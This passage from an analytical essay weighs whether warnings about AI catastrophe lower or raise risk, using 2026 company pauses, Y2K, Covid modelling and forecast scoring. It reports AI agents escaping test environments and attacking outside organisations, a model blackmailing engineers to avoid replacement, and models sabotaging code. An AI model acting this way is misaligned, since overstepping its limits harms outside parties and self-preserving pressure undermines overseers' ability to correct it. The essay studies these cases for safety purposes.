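An ordinary researcher can therefore ignore the effect of their own figure, but not the combined effect of their colleagues' figures. If the field's average is 40%, the risk in the example is 16%, so an accurate estimate is 16%. But if everyone reasons this way, the average falls to 16%, people relax, and the risk rises to 30%. The researchers can all be right only if they all say 25%, because an average of 25% leads to a risk of 25%.

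## Does alarm lower the risk or raise it?

Most of the examples in the last section assumed that alarm lowers the risk. For that to happen, a warning has to convince people that AI is dangerous, they have to do more about it as a result, and what they do has to make a catastrophe less likely. There is some evidence for the first two steps and very little for the third.

Alarm can also lead to the wrong kind of effort. A frightened government might fund safety research, or it might rush to build powerful AI before its rivals do. Take the researcher from the first section, who gives an adequate response a 75% chance and puts the risk at 8% with one and 40% without one, for a total of 16%. Suppose an alarming report raises the chance of an adequate response to 80%, but also leads countries to race, so that the risk without an adequate response rises to 50%. The total risk is then 0.8 × 8% +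 0.2 × 50% = 16.4%, so the report slightly increases the risk even though it makes an adequate response more likely. It would lower the total only if the risk without an adequate response stayed below 48%.

### Who believes a warning

The warnings of September 2026 reached a huge audience, but the view count on Coxon's post doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Axios reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear these probabilities as a safety alarm. Inside a company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, so support for restrictions needn't come from a fear of extinction.

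Many people also distrusted those giving the warnings. Some saw Hubinger's statement as "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Futurism's *Blame Game* makes a similar charge against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and says the more threatening a problem the industry comes up with, the sooner it can sell the solution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

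A company in the lead could gain from rules that stop every company from advancing. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo noticed that companies a few months behind the leader also have a reason to "raise all this fuss about safety", as he told the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. A sceptic can therefore explain away a warning from any AI company, but a resignation like Coxon's is harder to dismiss as marketing.

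Warnings that fail can make people ignore later ones, especially when the warnings are forecasts with dates. Kokotajlo told Sun that 2027 is "going to be a mess", because he and his co-authors will have got some things wrong and critics will focus on those. Earlier failures can't have made everyone ignore later warnings, though, since the warnings of 2026 spread so widely.

People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing mentioned possible catastrophic outcomes, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), and investors bought the shares anyway. They may not have believed the warning, or they may have thought Anthropic would build the technology whether or not they invested.

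### Forecasts, incidents and the pauses of 2026

The government institutes founded in 2023 are probably the best evidence that forecasts can lead to safety efforts, because no AI disaster had happened by then. But politicians had also just seen what chatbots could do, which might have worried them even without safety researchers' warnings. Growth in safety staff and funding is even harder to interpret, because a growing AI industry hires more people of every kind, including more people to build AI.

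One of the field's best-known commitments was also abandoned despite years of warnings. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's staff included some of the people most worried about AI, so competition seems to have mattered more than belief in the danger.

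The companies did slow parts of their work later that year, mostly after something had gone wrong:

| Month in 2026 | What the company did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training | Its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
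| September | OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models | An agent in training had got past limits on its internet access |
| November | Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

80,000 Hours describes how an OpenAI model used previously unknown security flaws to escape its test environment and attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Press reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to the agent in the table, and the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites. In either case, OpenAI was reacting to an event rather than to an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

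The November delay is the case most likely to have been a response to forecasts. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said it followed neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic also moved over 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But its own models had broken into other organisations a few months earlier, and those incidents may well have made the precautions easier to justify.

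Calls for restraint had been growing since the summer. Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means slowing progress in the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused". He compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

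Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says he had become convinced over the previous few months that funding more safety work wasn't enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, which is an observation about the technology, not a forecast or a response to an accident. Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply had appeared only days before the essay, so public alarm may have affected when he published it, but it can't explain a change of mind that took months.

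The warnings still deserve some of the credit. If nobody had warned about AI systems slipping out of control, the attack on Hugging Face might have looked like an ordinary security failure. Suppose that in a given year a company has a 5% chance of pausing with warnings alone, 20% with an incident alone, 50% with both, and 0% with neither. Warnings then add 5 percentage points in a year without an incident and 30 in a year with one. Ord expected something like this in 2020, when he thought near misses would alert people to the danger.

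By the end of 2026 the result was a series of voluntary measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading companies agree not to push their models past a set level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, until they could monitor the models properly. There is no binding deal, and the proposal names no first threshold, according to Under30CEO. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI also agreed to let in some outside evaluators. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

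The American government was reluctant to require more. In August the White House had a plan to vet the most capable models before wide release. But in late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the safety accord he signed with the companies that week was voluntary. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a law that bans superintelligence outright. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, while Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days.

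### How much the effort achieves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and release their systems. He disagrees with people who imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Researchers make the same assumption as Amodei whenever they count on a response to lower the risk in their estimates. The assumption is plausible, but they can't check it directly and can only measure how AI systems behave in tests.

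Anthropic's work on blackmail shows what such effort can do and why the measurements can mislead. In fictional test situations, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this kind of behaviour. When they trained a model on transcripts of it behaving well in thousands of situations like those in the tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

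But training that closely resembles a test can improve the test result without making the model much safer in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes the remaining problems harder to detect. They got an equally good result by training a model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

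A year after the blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Effort can fix failures that researchers know about, but whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the failures they haven't found. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* similarly describes its own evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

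Slowing down gives researchers more time, but people disagree about how much they need. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. A six-week delay by one company is about a ninth as long and might not slow its competitors at all.

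Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that a deal between countries is probably necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about America acting alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so America might lose less of its lead than people fear. Alarm that creates public pressure in only one country could therefore achieve quite a lot if ChinaTalk is right, but much less if Lifland is.

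### Fear as a reason to build AI

Fear of AI helped create OpenAI, one of the companies now racing to build it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

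The warnings changed the founders' beliefs and led to a great deal of effort, some of it on safety research but much of it on making AI more capable. Ord worried that the least concerned developers would be the ones to go ahead. OpenAI's founding suggests that very concerned people may also go ahead if each of them thinks that somebody will build AI and that they would do it more responsibly.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees followed similar reasoning when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei argues in his September essay that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts in his essays, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone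 does their job.

It is hard to say how much of the race would have happened without these fears. Google already had a strong AI group in 2015, and the possible profits would have attracted other companies. But rivals rushed to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so the race might have started later without OpenAI. OpenAI's early safety researchers also developed methods that the whole industry came to use, and some of those researchers might have had fewer resources elsewhere. The case shows that alarm can push people towards building AI faster, but not that the warnings before 2015 did more harm than good.

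### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* drew the same objection, that a warning can encourage the race it describes. The scenario came out in April 2025, and millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. It describes American and Chinese AI projects racing to superintelligence and has two endings, one where the race continues and another where the leading project slows down. Its authors say in a footnote that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They "emphatically" deny doing so and hope that the events they describe won't happen.

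Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that, despite good intentions, the scenario made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable and by obscuring both its critical assumptions and the points at which people could still change course. A reader who decides that nobody can stop the race has no reason to support a treaty, and may prefer to be on the winning side. In the two-case formula, fatalism lowers the chance of an adequate response.

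Kokotajlo accepts part of this criticism. He told Sun that AI companies might use *AI 2027* in presentations to investors, raise more money and go faster. He said they might also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. This worry "does keep me up at night a bit", he said.

He replied that the companies already want to go fast and would find another excuse without *AI 2027*, so he doubts it makes much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also thinks the benefits are worth the risk, because people who understand where AI is heading are more likely to avoid the danger. He said that if a bus is heading for a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver might accelerate, and his best hope is that the driver brakes.

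A critic could ask why the scenario should influence the public if it has little influence on the companies. Kokotajlo's position is reasonable if most of the public hadn't yet thought about the danger, while the companies already had strong reasons to race. His position is weaker when applied to governments, which control far more resources than any AI company and can still choose between racing and restraint.

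Vance's reaction doesn't settle the dispute. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America paused. He was willing to discuss a pause, which Kokotajlo would welcome, but his first concern was the race with China, which the critics feared the scenario would encourage. American officials had worried about competition with China long before 2025, so Vance might have given the same answer without reading the scenario.

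Kokotajlo told Sun that readers sometimes thought he and his co-authors were more confident than they were. *AI 2027* was their best guess, but he considered the chance of events happening exactly as it describes extremely small. He hoped other people would write alternative scenarios to show readers a range of possible futures, but a contest brought in only about 15, most of them poor. His group later wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action and so answers part of Huang's complaint, but it came out more than a year after the frightening scenario. Axios' *First look* quotes him as saying that it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that probably won't listen.

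### Warnings as training data

Sun also asked Kokotajlo about another way a warning could come true, through a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from this text that AI systems behave badly, and then behave that way itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant.

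Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on this idea. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. The models differed in the text about AI that they had seen during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Each model processed about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words:

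- The *unfiltered* model learned from ordinary internet text.
- The *filtered* model learned from the same text after the researchers had removed most discussion of AI and stories about evil non-human minds.
- The *misalignment* model learned from the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AI systems that make bad choices.
- The *alignment* model learned from the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AI systems that make good choices in similar situations.

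The artificial documents made up about 1% of the training data for each of the last two models. The researchers then presented 4,174 situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In an example based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI system designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI system's own goals.

The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so that they could see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

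| Model | Situations the documents covered | Situations they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models less aligned. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including neutral discussion and science fiction, so we can't tell from this result how much of the harm comes from safety researchers' warnings.

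Adding more text about misaligned AI is a closer test of what further warnings might do. It raised the rate of bad choices by 6 percentage points in situations the documents covered, but did not raise it in others. The added text came to about 5.5 billion tokens. A thousand copies of a long, 50,000-token scenario in the training data would be less than 1% of that.

Commercial models go through further training after pretraining to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the misalignment model now made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one. They suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But in some versions where they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm remained after the further training.

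Good examples helped much more, and more consistently. After the further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the alignment model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The documents behind this improvement often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a developer may not need to hide the danger from a model as long as the training data also contains plenty of examples of AI systems behaving well. The improvement came with a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average performance on tests of general ability.

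These results come from small models answering questions with two options, not from capable AI agents acting over days or weeks. The researchers trained each main version only once because of the cost and left out several kinds of further training that leading companies use. The experiment supports the idea that text about AI can influence a model's behaviour, but it can't show whether a published warning makes a real system more dangerous.

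Anthropic has seen signs of the same effect in much larger models. According to Euronews (2026), the company said that Claude's blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues, however, mostly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which they say left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

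In one experiment, training a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AI cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such stories can help, but it doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved AI caused the blackmail, because nobody removed those stories from the original training data to test whether the rate would fall.

Kokotajlo thinks this argument against warnings is silly. He told Sun that if a company's AI would take over because it had read about takeovers, the company is building AI the wrong way and something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared it to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket, in which case somebody should take them out but the astronauts still shouldn't board.

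This is a good reason not to rely on cleaning up the training data, but a weaker reason for people who write warnings to ignore the effect. Kokotajlo expects companies to race and cut corners, and if they build fragile systems, even a small harmful influence could matter. But a warning's effect on rival governments is harder to undo than its effect on training data, which a developer can counter with little effort by filtering out a famous scenario or adding good examples.

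### The sign and size of the net effect

Nobody knows whether warnings about AI have lowered or raised the risk so far. To find out, we would need to compare this world with one where researchers had kept quiet, but we can't observe that world. Estimates of the largest effects on each side depend heavily on what it would have been like. It might have had no government safety institutes and less safety research, but it might also have had no OpenAI or Anthropic.

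There is a modest case that further warnings lower the risk. By 2026 companies already had strong commercial reasons to build AI quickly, and governments already saw it as a source of national power. Another frightening forecast probably adds little to either motive. But limits on AI need support from voters and politicians, many of whom had only just heard of the danger. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a warning whose main message is that a government's rival is about to win.

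The size of the effect is even less certain than its direction. When warnings came without a new incident, the actions that followed were small compared with what many forecasters think is necessary. They included a six-week delay and some voluntary rules, while Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year would be enough. Nothing observed so far supports a response function as strong as the one in the last section's first example, where publishing 40% cut the risk to 16%. Warnings could still have a large effect if they help to bring about a treaty or prepare governments to act decisively after an accident. A forecaster has no reliable way to turn these possibilities into a correction to a published estimate, or even to tell whether the correction should be up or down.

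## What survival would and would not show about a forecast

Suppose there has been no existential catastrophe by 2100, and someone wants to know which of two old forecasts of catastrophe for the century was better, one of 10% or one of 50%. The usual method is to compare the probability each forecast implied for what happened. The first implied a 90% chance of survival and the second a 50% chance, so survival favors the 10% forecast by 1.8 to 1. A reader who had trusted both forecasts equally should now give the lower one about a 64% chance of being the better of the two.

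This is weak evidence after such a long wait. Five independent events of this kind, all ending well, would favor the lower forecast by about 19 to 1, but this century happens only once. The evidence is even weaker for smaller forecasts, since survival favors 1% over 10% by only 1.1 to 1. Survival would be strong evidence only against the most pessimistic forecasts. Answers in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders ranged from 5% to 95%, and survival would favor the lowest over the highest by 19 to 1.

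A catastrophe would favor the 50% forecast over a 10% forecast by 5 to 1, but after an extinction nobody would be left to score them. Any score that people live to read will therefore favor the lower forecasts, which gives a forecaster who cares only about their reputation in 2100 a reason to publish 0%.

### Two histories with the same ending

Survival shows even less about how dangerous AI was to begin with. In a *low-danger* history, the risk was 5% whether or not anyone did anything about it. In an *averted-danger* history, the risk was 40% and the response cut it to 5%. Survival has a 95% chance in both histories, so it is no evidence for one over the other. Surviving further centuries wouldn't help while the response continued, because the chance of surviving each one would still be 95% in both histories.

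The difference matters to anyone deciding in 2100 whether to keep funding the response. They can stop and save the money if the danger was always low, but stopping would make the risk eight times as high if the response was keeping it low.

The researcher who publishes 16% has the same problem. If an adequate response arrives, people can never directly test the researcher's estimate of a 40% chance of catastrophe without one. A colleague who had said 80% or 10% would get the same score. People could test the 40% only if no adequate response arrived, and even then the researcher gives humanity a 60% chance of surviving.

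### Evidence besides survival

Near misses can help distinguish between the two histories. Suppose that in the averted-danger history there is a 60% chance that some AI system gets most of the way to a catastrophe before a safeguard stops it, and a 10% chance in the low-danger history. Seeing such an event would favor averted danger by 6 to 1, while a century without one would favor low danger by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1.

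To use a near miss as evidence that a safeguard helped, investigators have to find out what stopped the system. If it stopped for unrelated reasons, the event doesn't show that the safeguard helped. It can also be hard to tell how close a near miss came to catastrophe. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, were a long way from causing an existential catastrophe.

Differences in precautions between companies or countries also provide evidence. If careless AI companies have many more serious accidents than careful ones, the precautions probably work. This comparison is only possible for smaller accidents, because an extinction caused by one company would kill everyone at the others too. Companies with the most dangerous systems may also take the most precautions, which would make the precautions look less useful than they are.

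Developers can also remove a safeguard in a closed test environment and watch what the AI system does. This comes closest to observing the baseline, but a safe test can't include the catastrophe itself or show how companies and governments would behave if they weren't worried about AI.

### The year 2000 problem

Schubert counts the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, among the disasters averted through hard work. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet New Year showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor. But the economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money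 spent specifically on the problem was wasted.

The quiet New Year fits both views. In November 1999, the US Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* forecast limited costs, partly because American firms and agencies seemed to be doing the necessary work. The forecast proved accurate, but its accuracy doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs.

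Some countries, however, had prepared far less than others. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body sponsored by the United Nations, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for how many computer systems each had. Its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center saw no significant difference in outcomes between those who started early and those who started late. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, according to Quiggin, and Italy came through safely. So did schools and small businesses that had made few preparations.

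This is what we would expect if the danger had been low, and it surprised people who had believed otherwise. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had predicted in early 1999 that the most serious effects would probably be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A year later, the committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

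Defenders of the repairs had several explanations:

- **Less dependence on computers.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe relied less on technology. Quiggin replies that this can't explain Italy, and that countries with older computers should have had more trouble.
- **Learning from others.** The cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents, so late starters could do the same work cheaply. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have waited too.
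- **Hidden failures.** Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the center's website, although reliable news services had found problems in many of them. Countries could hide small failures this way, but hardly a national power cut.
- **Backup plans.** Some organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready. This is close to the policy Quiggin recommends for most systems, which is to fix them when they fail.

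Learning from others is the strongest of these explanations. Late starters could copy cheap repair methods only because others had already developed and tested them. The comparison between countries therefore shows roughly what extra spending achieved in one country while others were also making repairs. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if no country had made any.

People who agree there was overspending still disagree about how much. The research firm IDC used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge what would have happened with less preparation. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* reports IDC's estimate that the United States overspent by up to $41 billion and the world by $66–76 billion. The Senate committee cites IDC's estimates that the United States spent $134 billion in total and the world $320 billion.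 Together these figures suggest that at most about 31% of American spending and 24% of world spending was unnecessary, well short of "most".

Direct tests settled part of the Y2K argument before the deadline. Many frightening predictions depended on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. After further testing in the last months of 1999, the projection fell to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee. The danger from chips was therefore probably low all along. Accounting and payroll software used dates much more heavily, so repairs there may well have prevented serious trouble.

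### The 510,000 deaths in Report 9

With Covid, many people judged a conditional estimate by what happened after its condition had failed. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, modelled the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The paper, better known as Imperial College's Report 9, gave different death tolls for different responses:

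| Response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No controls, and nobody changes their behaviour | About 510,000 |
| *Mitigation*: isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing the elderly, to slow the epidemic | About 250,000 |
| *Suppression*: distancing for everyone plus other measures, to make case numbers fall | 5,600–120,000 over two years |

For the United States, the estimates were 2.2 million deaths without any response and 1.1–1.2 million with mitigation.

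Britain went into lockdown a week later, and far fewer than 510,000 people died there over the next two years. Ferguson and colleagues had given that figure as a warning of what would happen if neither the government nor the public responded, which they called "unlikely". Critics often cited the lower death toll as proof that the model had failed, but the figure didn't apply to a country in lockdown. Even a country whose government did nothing wouldn't have tested it properly, because the researchers thought people would very probably change their behaviour anyway.

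The estimate could still be criticized, because researchers could check the figures behind it whatever the government did. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that the virus killed 0.9% of the people it infected, and calculated that without a response it would infect 81% of the population. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so this gives roughly 470,000 deaths, close to the model's total. They thought the death rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%, which would put the total between about 210,000 and 740,000. Scientists could narrow that range by studying infections in a country that had locked down, which would improve the estimate of deaths without a lockdown.

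Forecasters of AI catastrophe have few inputs like this. They can measure how often a model sabotages code in a test, but they have no tested way to convert that rate into a probability of extinction.

Report 9's suppression estimates vary about twentyfold, depending on how easily the virus spreads, which measures a government adopts and when it triggers them. Someone who offers that many scenarios could claim success after almost any outcome by picking the closest one. Ferguson and colleagues made this harder by describing each measure precisely. For example, they assumed that 70% of households would comply with a rule that people with symptoms stay at home for seven days. A critic can check whether people did that, and then use the estimate for the policy closest to what happened.

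### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Epidemiologists also had past epidemics and a theory of how infections spread. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of either. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but no earlier event is similar enough to extinction by AI to base an estimate on. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

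In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. Survival until 2100 would favor the superforecasters only slightly, because it is just 1.03 times as likely under their estimate as under the experts'.

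A good record on other questions may not show that a catastrophe forecast is reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one scored higher. This is a strong objection to trusting anybody's choice between 1% and one in a million. It applies less to estimates of 25% or 50%, because a forecaster who habitually gave such figures for very rare events would soon have a bad record. But a good record on elections wouldn't show that the same person understands AI.

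Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address AI risk through policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high.

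The reader has a point, because a government has to treat the risk as large or small whether or not it writes down a number. Leaving AI alone is also a choice, and a bad one if the danger is great enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology they can't be confident humanity would survive is enough to justify precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that multiplying small, invented probabilities by enormous losses could justify almost anything. Their worry is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a testing programme, but it doesn't justify treating an unknown risk as zero.

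Another reader doubted that AI risk has a usable baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product. This is a problem for a baseline of "no safety work", but less so for one like Shah's, which removes only the extra work of a particular group.

### Can "the response saved us" be wrong?

If a century passed without a catastrophe, safety researchers could say that their work had prevented one, while extinction would leave nobody to tell them they were wrong. Quiggin noticed a similar advantage for people who recommended expensive Y2K repairs. They could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, but anyone who had recommended waiting would take the blame for a failure.

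The claim that a response worked may still be true, and Y2K shows how people can test it. The Senate committee wrongly predicted worse problems abroad, then looked for reasons why they hadn't happened. Some of those reasons may be correct, but an explanation that appears only after a failed prediction deserves less trust until somebody checks it independently. According to Quiggin's *Y2K*, the sceptics had predicted during 1999 that the New Year would be a non-event even for schools, businesses and entire countries that had done little or nothing to prepare.

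Consultants at the Gartner Group estimated that about a third of the failures would happen before 2000, so people could check part of the forecast before the deadline. Quiggin reasoned that there should therefore be about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

A forecaster who wants credit for an averted AI catastrophe would have to make similar commitments:

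- They need to name the baseline and describe an adequate response clearly enough that others can tell whether it arrived.
- They need to say which accidents or test results they expect by which dates, and where precautions should make a difference.
- They need to say how far they would lower the baseline estimate if those signs didn't appear.
- They need to say what they would conclude if the response failed and nothing bad happened.

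People often don't commit to lowering their estimate of catastrophe. A researcher who would treat a near miss as evidence of danger has to treat the absence of one as evidence of safety, even if it is weaker evidence. Otherwise, no outcome could lower the estimate.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, recommends stating in advance how particular events would change an estimate. Its example is an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. A worried forecaster who thinks the attack is 80% likely would raise their estimate of existential risk from 10% to 10.2% if it happened. A sceptic who thinks it is 1% likely would raise theirs from one in a million to one in a thousand.

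The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk, already adds one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. Once both people have written down their numbers, anyone can find such a mistake without waiting for an attack or for 2100.

Sceptics also need to say in advance what evidence would count against their estimates. Someone who says the danger was always 5% could treat every near miss as proof that ordinary precautions work, just as a worried researcher could credit every year without a catastrophe to efforts to reduce the risk.

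Some worried researchers expect a sudden catastrophe with no near misses, so they can offer few early signs. They can still say what they would conclude if people built superintelligence without the safeguards they consider essential and humanity survived. That outcome would favor a baseline estimate of 40% over one of 95% by 12 to 1.

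## Ways to score forecasts that affect what they predict

The most common way to grade a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 25% scores 0.0625 if the event doesn't happen and 0.5625 if it does.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*. If the true chance of an event is 25% whatever the forecaster publishes, forecasting 25% gives the best expected score, 0.1875, and forecasting 32% gives a worse one, about 0.192. This result assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated that assumption explicitly in 1956, and according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most later work on scoring rules also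 relies on it.

A catastrophe estimate that alarms people breaks the assumption. If the forecaster publishes p and the realized risk is r, the expected Brier score is

r × (1 − p)² + (1 − r) × p²

In the earlier example where alarm lowers the risk, r = 0.40 − 0.6p. Substituting this gives

0.4 − 1.4p + 2.2p²

which is lowest at p = 1.4 / 4.4, or about 32%.

| Published figure | Realized risk | Expected score |
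|---|---|---|
| 16% | 30% | 0.232 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| 32% | 21% | 0.177 |
| 40% | 16% | 0.192 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.250 |

The self-consistent 25% is the only accurate forecast in the table, but 32% scores better. The expected score is the sum of r(1 − r), which measures how unpredictable the event is even to someone who knows the true risk, and (p − r)², which is the penalty for inaccuracy. Moving from 25% to 32% adds a penalty of 0.012 but reduces the unpredictability term from 0.188 to 0.165.

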